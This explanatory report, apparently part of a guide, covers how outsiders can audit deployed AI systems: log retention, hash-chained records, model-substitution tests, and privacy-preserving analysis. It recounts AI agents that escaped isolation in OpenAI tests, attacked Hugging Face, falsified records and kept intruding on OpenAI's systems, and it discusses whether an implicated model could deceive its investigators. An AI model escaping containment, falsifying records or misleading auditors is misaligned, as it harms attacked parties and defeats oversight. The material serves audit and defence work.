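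A small random sample is enough to estimate how often common faults occur. If the assistant invents a ruling in 1% of letters, a sample of 1,000 letters will give an estimate between about 0.4% and 1.6% in 95% of cases. But if an official complains about one particular letter, a sample of one letter in 100 has a 99% chance of missing it. If an attack is split over two sessions, sampling sessions at the same rate would capture both only once in 10,000 cases, unless the developer sampled whole accounts instead of sessions.

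Event-triggered capture uses little storage and suits faults that the developer already understands. It must save what happened before and after the event. In the Opus 4.7 run, the model spent about 1,800 actions failing to break into its intended target before it found the real company, and a recording that began with the attack would not have shown why it went looking. Auditors also can't calculate a failure rate from the captured sessions unless someone counts the sessions that triggered nothing. If the trigger stops working, as Anthropic's biological filters did, auditors will have no captured sessions to inspect.

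Keeping full logs gives investigators the most options, but the logs have to be kept for longer than it takes to notice a problem. Someone opened the agents' notebook after three days. The first of the break-ins disclosed in July went unnoticed for about three months, the January attack for seven, and the missing filters for up to eleven. Logs kept for 30 days would have covered only the notebook. Anthropic could investigate the other cases because it had kept transcripts of its own tests and its contractors' work for much longer than it normally keeps customers' conversations.

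By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards, and it is now moving towards 30-day retention for customers of its most capable models. This would affect customers whose contracts currently provide for no storage. A hacking campaign or an attempt to develop a biological weapon may consist of requests that each look harmless, as ai.rud.is explains. Anthropic has also caught several attackers using a customer's stolen account against that customer, and spotted them only by comparing many requests over time. Thirty days should be enough for much of this work, though a patient attacker could spread the requests over a longer period.

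Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer periods from the start for risky uses, such as agents that make financial decisions or have access to a user's accounts. This is a sensible basis, but the extension depends on somebody noticing the incident before the logs are deleted. A developer can partly make up for this by keeping a random sample of whole sessions for much longer, and a permanent record of versions, filter settings and daily flag counts that contains no user text.

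The ministry could do the same with its 2,000 letters a day. If it kept every session for 90 days and a random 1% for two years, the long-term sample would grow to about 14,600 letters, enough to compare the rate of invented rulings before and after each update and to have a good chance of containing any fault that affects at least one letter in 5,000. The drawback is that subsidy applicants' details would stay on file for longer. Even so, if a court asked about a letter from the previous year, the ministry would probably no longer have the session, unless someone had raised the problem within 90 days.

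## Whether the records shown to an auditor can be trusted

An auditor who reads a log depends on whoever wrote it, stored it and handed it over. Suppose the developer of the ministry's drafting assistant gives an auditor 5,000 sessions, and 50 of them contain an invented ruling. Before reporting an error rate of 1%, the auditor needs to answer four questions:

- Are the records complete, or did the software lose some sessions or parts of them?
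- Has anyone altered them since the software wrote them?
- Who chose these 5,000 sessions, and by what rule?
- Did they come from the model that the officials actually use?

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of an outside team struggling with these questions concerns internal test runs, not a public product. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specified weakness. Agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages through an internal software repository, and many went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of them ran on a research model that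 OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked on seven agreed questions, such as how the agents reasoned and whether the agents took steps to conceal their actions. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and they interviewed nine of its researchers. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask its staff for data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

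OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited verbatim quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. METR states that the report notes any other removal by OpenAI that mattered to the conclusions.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. OpenAI's technical report describes agents leaving notes for one another in the repository as early as May. Agents also kept breaking into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. METR's remit excluded both periods, as well as the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this account also leaves out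 the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. METR summarises the instructions but does not print them.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked. Its staff had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. That is a sensible way to find an attack, but it can miss agents that helped prepare the attack or worked on something else.

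To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the matching transcripts for only three. This estimate was very rough, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but it suggested that most of the evidence was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and concluded that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

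METR had already proposed a broader set of data on 3 August but offered to continue without it. OpenAI accepted that offer because assembling the data would take substantial extra time. After the second visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple rule: every ExploitGym run by either model between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address. The investigators then tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages, and the likely agent but not the action for six. They could not trace the remaining one.

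| Visit | Transcripts | Share of relevant activity covered | What the investigators understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, as estimated afterwards | The main kinds of message and the agents' reasoning about ethics, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | The order of events, the large joint projects and the agents that led them |

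The extra transcripts changed the findings considerably. Greenblatt writes that the team didn't discover until the third visit that agents had falsified some of the records and that one agent had coordinated much of the work. The team reached a decent understanding of many of these points only on the last day. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report would have included none of them.

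METR's figure of a little over 90% is reasonable, although a sample of 100 is consistent with anything from about 86% to 97%. Much of the gap comes from transcripts that break off early or lost a stretch when a test machine was reset. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

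Tracing messages can show only how well the transcripts cover the message board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though METR believes this was a small share of their communication. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it, so METR cannot rule out that agents had edited it. OpenAI also supplied both sets of records. A developer who wanted to hide a group of agents could delete both their transcripts and their messages, and the trace would still succeed for 93 messages in 100. METR noticed no sign of removals, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

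### Relying on AI analysts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not read them in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the searching, sorting and summarising, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of the analysis was wrong. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct look more innocent than it was.

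GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR did not catch it lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the team does not believe the model deceived them, but cannot confirm this.

This weakens some of METR's findings more than others. A person can check an analyst's claim that a particular action wrote a particular message by opening the transcript, but if the analyst reports that it searched 1,300 transcripts and found nothing, nobody can check that without repeating the search. METR's findings that agents very rarely thought about hiding from humans, and that none of them tried to alert anyone, both depend on such a search. These findings warrant caution because the first search for deception missed misconduct that a later, more specific search found.

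An auditor could measure how often an analyst model misses things by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many it flags. Using another company's model would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer is unlikely to want a competitor's servers to process its raw chains of thought. A model with downloadable weights could run on the developer's own machines instead.

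### Hashes and hash-chained logs

Tracing messages helps auditors check whether the records are complete. To check whether anyone has altered a record, they can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. An auditor who noted a transcript's hash in March can therefore recompute it in June to see whether the transcript has changed.

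A separate hash for each record would not reveal that someone had deleted a record together with its hash. A hash-chained log links the records to prevent this. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, computes the hash of each entry from the hash of the previous entry, a sequence number and the new content:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *m*ᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, *i* the sequence number and *m*ᵢ the content of entry *i*. If the ministry kept such a log of its letters, it would work as follows:

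1. The software hashes a fixed starting value, the number 1 and the record of the first letter. It stores the result, *h*₁, with that record.
2. For the second letter it hashes *h*₁, the number 2 and the second record, which gives *h*₂. It continues in this way for every later letter.
3. Suppose someone later removes an invented ruling from the second record. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different value for *h*₂, so the stored one no longer fits.
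4. If the culprit replaces *h*₂ as well, the third entry no longer fits, because its hash was computed from the old *h*₂. Deleting the second entry breaks the chain in the same place and leaves a gap in the numbering.

Someone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry, recompute every later hash, and produce a new chain that passes verification. The ministry could make such changes detectable by sending the latest hash every night to an outside party, such as a court or its auditor. If anyone later changed an entry from that day or earlier, the recomputed final hash for that day would not match the deposited one. The deposited hash reveals nothing readable about the letters. The chain doesn't need to keep their text forever either: *aiAuthZ* hashes a digest of the content, so an operator can erase the text after a set period and still verify the chain.

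Hashes can also help make the selection of sessions fair. Before an audit, the developer makes a numbered list of all sessions with a hash for each, hashes the list, and gives the auditor the result. The auditor then picks session numbers at random. The developer can't replace an embarrassing session undetected after the auditor picks it, but it could have left that session off the list from the start.

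A hash-chained log with an outside deposit is good evidence that nobody has changed its entries since the deposit. It does not prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them, or that the software recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another such log, states that it does not try to guarantee completeness.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness by giving a hash chain to a harness, the program that runs an agent and usually also writes its log. They made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

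Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 unmodified runs because it rejected certain replies and did not record the replies or the rejections. Even careful readers often miss alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, the most reliable AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

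### A second record

Comparing the log with a record written by a different program worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Differences between the ledger and the log showed what had been left out of the log and what had been made up. In one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the framework.

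The ministry is better placed than most to check the developer's records, because its own software and the developer's servers can both log every request. If the ministry logged 2,014 requests on a given day and the developer logged 1,990, the developer's log is missing 24, and the session identifiers show which ones. Comparing the logs can't reveal a request that neither side recorded, or confirm the raw chain of thought, which only the developer can read.

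*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why a claim about an agent is easier to refute than to support. If a company claims that a person approved every external email in March, one email that provably lacked approval contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the auditor has seen every external email from that month. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor and operator should agree on which policy the claim refers to, which actions and dates it covers, which records would decide it, who writes those records, and how to reach a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

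In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed and hash-chained log lists three such emails and passes every check, but the mail server delivered four from the same account. The agent or a person using that account might have sent the fourth, so whether the agent broke the rule is undecidable until another record shows who sent it. It is more useful to report such a case as undecidable and name the missing record than to count it as a pass or a violation.

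### Whether users get the model that was audited

A complete and accurate record may still describe a different system from the one the public uses. OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests without the filters, system prompts and automatic reviews it uses in its public products. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its remit. The transcripts are therefore good evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol may do without those safeguards, but weak evidence of what it does for customers.

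A provider may also serve a different model from the one it names. Cai, Shi and colleagues call this model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). The substitute might be a smaller model, a version trained further for another purpose, or a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The provider may do this for profit or because it is short of computing capacity at a busy hour.

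The clearest evidence that this happens concerns unofficial resellers, not the developers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined three services that sell access to well-known models without the developers' permission. They compared the services' replies with "fingerprints", the typical response patterns of known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed the check and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running, but not proof.

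Subtler substitutions are hard to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their quantised copies, but they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much either. Models can usually name their family but not their size or whether they are quantised, and a system prompt can make them give a false name. Log-probabilities are better evidence where the provider offers them.

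*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a stronger test that needs only text from the provider. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each of the provider's replies would be if that copy had written it:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σσₜ²

For each token *t*, *s*ₜ is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the expected surprisal under the advertised model, and σₜ² is the variance. If the advertised model wrote the reply, the reply's score *z* should usually be near zero. Honest providers use different sampling settings and system prompts, which tend to shift the scores of all replies together, so the test adjusts the temperature until the scores center on zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3, because a substitute model tends to produce a few replies that remain surprising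 at any temperature.

The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a substitute model answered one in ten of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the worst setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test never detected it at that rate, even with 400 requests. An outside auditor can't use the test on Claude or GPT-5.6, because it requires the advertised model's weights.

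A dishonest provider can also recognise an audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends familiar test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. An auditor should therefore use requests that look like ordinary work and send them from ordinary customers' accounts.

If the developer cooperates, the auditor can check more directly that the deployed model is the one audited. The auditor hashes the weights file during the audit, and the developer later shows that its servers have loaded a file with the same hash. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can attest to what is running inside them, so that the auditor doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. Providers would have to adopt suitable hardware and accept some loss of speed. Zero-knowledge proofs could serve the same purpose mathematically, but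 they are still very slow for large models. Matching weights would not show that the system prompt and filters are the same, so the developer would need to hash those as well.

The ministry can't do any of this alone, and the version name in its log is only what the developer reports. But if it reran the same past requests every month and counted the invented rulings again, it could ask the developer about any month when the count suddenly jumped.

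## The privacy of the people whose prompts are logged

Every past letter that the ministry reruns is about a real subsidy applicant, who may not know that the ministry uses an AI model. An auditor who reads the logs therefore learns about these applicants without their consent.

Prompts are unusually revealing because a person who wants useful advice has to explain their situation, often with documents attached. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found people delegating consequential work in over half of the Claude conversations they studied. People were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) classed only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, but consumers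 sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

Removing names does not make such text anonymous. If a letter mentions a goat farmer, a village of 100 people and a barn fire in March, any neighbour can tell who the applicant is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) takes three criteria for anonymity from draft guidelines of the European Data Protection Board. The data must contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, it must be impossible to match to information about the same person held elsewhere, and it must not support a specific conclusion about an individual. The farmer's letter fails all three. The ministry could also black out the farm, the village and the fire, but an auditor checking whether a cited ruling fits the case needs those facts.

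### Privacy and confidentiality

Privacy is a claim of the person the information is about, whereas confidentiality is a duty that someone owes to a client, employer or patient who entrusted them with information. Consent to an audit can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

Suppose a dairy farmer loses a subsidy because of a letter that cites an invented ruling. She waives her privacy and asks an auditor to read the official's whole session with the model. But the official had pasted in a rival dairy's accounts to compare the two applications, and the farmer cannot waive the ministry's duty to keep those accounts confidential. If the ministry blacks them out, the auditor may miss the cause of the error, since the model could have taken the false ruling from a note in them. An official who is already allowed to see the accounts could check, but that official works for the ministry, which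 is one of the parties under suspicion. The best compromise is probably an outside reader who is bound by the same duty as the ministry's staff and tells the auditor only whether the false ruling appears in the accounts.

Companies worry about confidentiality at least as much as privacy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers in regulated industries described strict rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. An employee's consent to share a conversation for research does not cover the employer's product plans that appear in it.

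### Clio: summaries of conversations that nobody reads

A developer can avoid some of these problems by having a model read the logs and showing people only the totals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Each answer is called a facet. The model's instructions tell it to leave out private details.
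2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the ones that are close together into clusters.
3. The system drops every cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
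5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

Analysts then browse the clusters, sorted from broad subjects to narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known subjects. Clio put 94% of them in the correct one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers think part of the drop came from the model's tendency to avoid writing or describing such material.

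They also tested how much private information remained after each step, using 5,000 real conversations. A model rated the text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and anything that pointed to a single person, a small group or a specific organisation counted as private. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, which fell to about 1.5% after the first step and to zero in the final cluster summaries.

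That last result is weaker than it looks because 5,000 conversations form few clusters. If each cluster contained about 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assumed in their cost estimate, there were about 50. Finding no private details in 50 summaries is consistent with up to about 6% of all such summaries containing them. The result also depends on a model's judgment, though that model classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

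### Outside researchers and an outside attack

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. In a pilot published in August 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. They received cluster summaries and counts, but not the conversations themselves. Their samples included no conversations from business customers.

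Anthropic reports that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of volunteered conversations, where they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

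Auditors mostly ask what the model did wrong. If they ask for a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one each time, however trivial. Anthropic warns that the 2024 accuracy figures apply to the subject of a conversation, and that nobody validated the tool for judging the model's behaviour. It also advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. An auditor therefore can't cite the 94% accuracy figure to support a finding that Claude flatters its users in a given share of conversations.

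Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in credits to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an outsider who already knew a few facts about a person could recover the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic target chats. They argue that Imperial's audit does not rule out such an attack, because the audit considered only outsiders working from published data, while researchers in the pilot know a study's design beforehand. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain, partly because it samples at random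 from a very large volume of traffic.

The two findings are compatible. Imperial's result is good evidence that the released summaries expose nobody to an ordinary intruder, but not that Clio's protections would hold against someone who tampers with a study while it is running. Annamalai and colleagues also found fewer vulnerable chats when the total number of chats was large. They want a mathematical guarantee instead of several imperfect filters. *Clio* offers none because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text, but *Urania* (2025) describes the first system for summarising conversations with such a guarantee.

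### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use

Chatterji and colleagues used fixed categories instead of letting clusters emerge. They sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from consumer accounts and picked one message from each. One model removed personal details, and others classified the message, for example as work or non-work, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers did not see the text, and their software did not display it.

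"How People Use ChatGPT" examined how use varied by occupation, which required combining messages with employment records for about 130,000 users. A vendor held those records in a data clean room, a computing environment that runs only approved calculations. Each query needed approval from six of the paper's co-authors and then from the vendor. No result could describe fewer than 100 users. A group of 99 anaesthesiologists, for example, would be left out or counted under a broader heading such as medical professionals.

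These precautions suit a study of ordinary use, but the sample would not serve an auditor well. Chatterji and colleagues left out users under 18, banned accounts, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. An auditor looking for harm to children, deliberate misuse, or conversations that a user later regretted would find most of the relevant material missing. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) now provides regular statistics on ChatGPT use that anyone can download.

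### Harms too rare to appear

Aggregate tools can help an auditor find common faults. For each cluster of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety filters raised a flag with how worrying a model judged the conversations to be. The filters wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An outside auditor could find the same faults without reading anyone's messages.

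Dropping small clusters can hide rare harms. Suppose a study covers 250,000 conversations and drops clusters of fewer than 50, a figure that Annamalai and colleagues give as an example. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 should appear about 25 times, so the system would drop it. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that harm would occur about 1,000 times a day. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that Clio is "not useful" for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

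A minimum cluster size does not guarantee privacy. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration. The system suppresses the remaining figure, but anyone can work out that one user was highly frustrated.

Differential privacy prevents such deductions by adding random noise to the results. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible results *S*,

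Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Under differential privacy, including or leaving out one person's data barely changes the probability of any published result. The smaller the privacy parameter ε, the stronger the protection. At ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5%.

A standard way to publish a count in which each person appears at most once is to add a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale 1/ε. The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε = 0.1.

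If the assistant's invented rulings harmed four beekeepers, the published count would be 4 plus noise that lies between −30 and +30 in 95% of cases. The ministry might publish 19 or −8, and the result would be negative about a third of the time, so an auditor could not tell from the count whether there were four victims or none. If there were 4,000 victims, the same noise would usually change the count by less than 1%.

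With ε = 0.1, an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can treat any published count above 23 as a sign of harm. There must be about 46 victims for the count to have a 95% chance of exceeding 23, so differential privacy at this setting hides roughly the same harms as a minimum group size of 50. With ε = 1, five victims would be enough, but one person's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of 2.7. The auditor cannot average out the noise by repeating the question, because the values of ε add up. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 give the same protection as one answer at ε = 1.

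This is not the fault of the noise or the threshold, because a method that reliably reveals whether four particular people were harmed also reveals something about those people. An auditor looking for a harm that rare needs permission to see individual records.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court has given outsiders that kind of permission over OpenAI's objections. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their articles. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI no longer had to keep new conversations under that order after September.

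In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only what was relevant. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The court relied on three protections for users: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting who could read the conversations and for what purpose.

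In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also accuse it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content in its training data and ChatGPT's replies. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide central questions without a trial.

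The newspapers' lawyers obtained complete conversations, while the academics in Anthropic's pilot got only summaries. None of the users in the sample had to agree. The court had to find only that the protections were adequate for this lawsuit, not that the conversations were anonymous, so the case is a weak precedent for releasing logs more widely. It does support giving a few readers access under enforceable rules. The accusation about deleted logs also shows why a developer should record what it deletes and under which rule. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell deletion that protects users from deletion that destroys evidence.

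### Zero data retention

Some customers avoid the problem through a zero-data-retention contract, under which the developer keeps nothing unless the law requires it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company's exception covers images that may show child sexual abuse.

If prompts are not retained, filters can still check each request, but the developer cannot spot an attack spread over several harmless-looking ones. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze of OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Long tasks have the same problem, for example when an agent keeps working after a user has told it to stop.

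Anthropic responded by requiring customers of its most capable models to accept 30 days of storage, starting with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might harm its business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and in August it announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across conversations that stay on the customer's own servers or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives only a signal giving the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer can investigate and decide whether to show OpenAI the text.

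In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Automated monitors search the logs for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains. In November 2026 the 30-day rule was still the default, but with a temporary exception for many of the customers most likely to object to it.

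Both systems are better for an audit than storing nothing, because the log still exists in the customer's cloud. The ministry could keep its sessions there and open them to an auditor of its choice. But someone auditing the developer would have to ask each customer separately, and a customer whose staff misused the model has a reason to refuse. At a minimum, the developer should show the auditor how many flags of each type its monitors raised and what customers reported doing about them. Neither system covers the conversations of ordinary consumers.

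### How an auditor could read the sessions that matter

Developers and auditors have four main ways to get from totals to actual text.

| Route | Who agrees | What the auditor gains | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | The user, for chosen conversations | Full detail about a complaint | Harms that users don't notice or want to hide |
| Consent at sign-up | Every user, in general terms | Large random samples | Users who opt out |
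| Staged unsealing | Whoever approves each stage | Detail about rare, flagged harms | Harms that the first stage does not flag |
| Secure room | The holder of the records | Full text, including unflagged sessions | The chance to take evidence away and recheck it |

Donation respects users best because they know what they are handing over. Anthropic uses a form of donation in its research interviews, where participants choose during the session what the company may share with outside researchers or journalists. But volunteers do not represent all users, as the pilot's trouble with WildChat showed. For example, someone who uses a model to harass a former partner will not donate the conversation, and the former partner cannot donate it either.

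Consent at sign-up gives a much more representative sample, but it is weak consent because few people who accept a privacy policy are thinking about an auditor reading their messages two years later. It also doesn't cover the farmer whose details an official typed in. A secure room reduces the damage an auditor could do with what they read but doesn't supply consent, so it works best combined with another route.

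Under staged unsealing, the auditor sees more detail only when the previous stage has given a reason for it. Anthropic already does something like this internally. When it runs Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the check for private details, and can trace results back to accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff see the results, and a few designated reviewers may then read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation broke its rules.

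For an outside audit, someone other than the developer and the auditor should approve each stage, much as a public authority decides which vetted researchers may use platform data in the EU. In the ministry's case, the stages could be as follows:

1. A program checks every citation in a month's 60,000 letters against a database of rulings and reports only the number it cannot find, say 600.
2. The auditor sees those 600 citations and the passages the assistant retrieved, with the applicants' details blacked out. In most cases this shows whether the false ruling came from the document store or the model.
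3. For perhaps 30 letters that remain unexplained, the auditor asks to read the full session in a secure room, giving a reason for each.

The auditor also has to check the letters that the program did not flag, in case it missed any invented rulings. By the 3/*p* rule, finding none in a random sample of 300 would show only that the rate is below about 1%, and 1% of the 59,400 unflagged letters is 594, almost as many as the program found. The auditor would do better to check 3,000. This check requires only the citations, so the 3,000 applicants would keep their privacy. Checking whether genuine rulings fit the applicants' cases would require the facts of each case, so the ministry would have to accept either a less certain answer or more reading of applicants' files.

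## Protecting trade secrets, model weights and the auditor's tests

Developers have secrets of their own, and when they turn an auditor away they usually cite security. The word covers several separate harms:

- A competitor learns a trade secret, such as how the developer trained the model.
- Someone steals the weights or builds a working imitation of the model.
- Someone gains a dangerous capability, for example by getting hold of a version that will help with cyberattacks.

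An auditor who reads training documents could leak trade secrets but not model weights. An auditor who tests an unfiltered model through an interface learns little about how to build one, but anyone who stole the auditor's password could misuse the model.

### Which access creates which risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate the risks of each kind of access in a matrix. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support and advice from 39 experts. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives their ratings for the harms listed above, alongside Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels. A dash means they gave no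 rating.

| Kind of access | Trade secrets | Theft or imitation of the model | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model and reading its output (AL1–AL2) | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading weights or activations (AL2–AL3) | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing weights or safety controls (AL2–AL3) | – | Medium | High |
| Training data and methods (AL2–AL3) | High | – | Medium |
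| Test data and results (AL1–AL2) | Medium | – | Low |
| Servers and computing equipment (AL2–AL3) | Low | Medium | Medium |

Even prompting carries a medium risk of theft, because a competitor can train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. But DeepSeek would have needed only a customer's access, so refusing auditors that access hardly reduces the risk.

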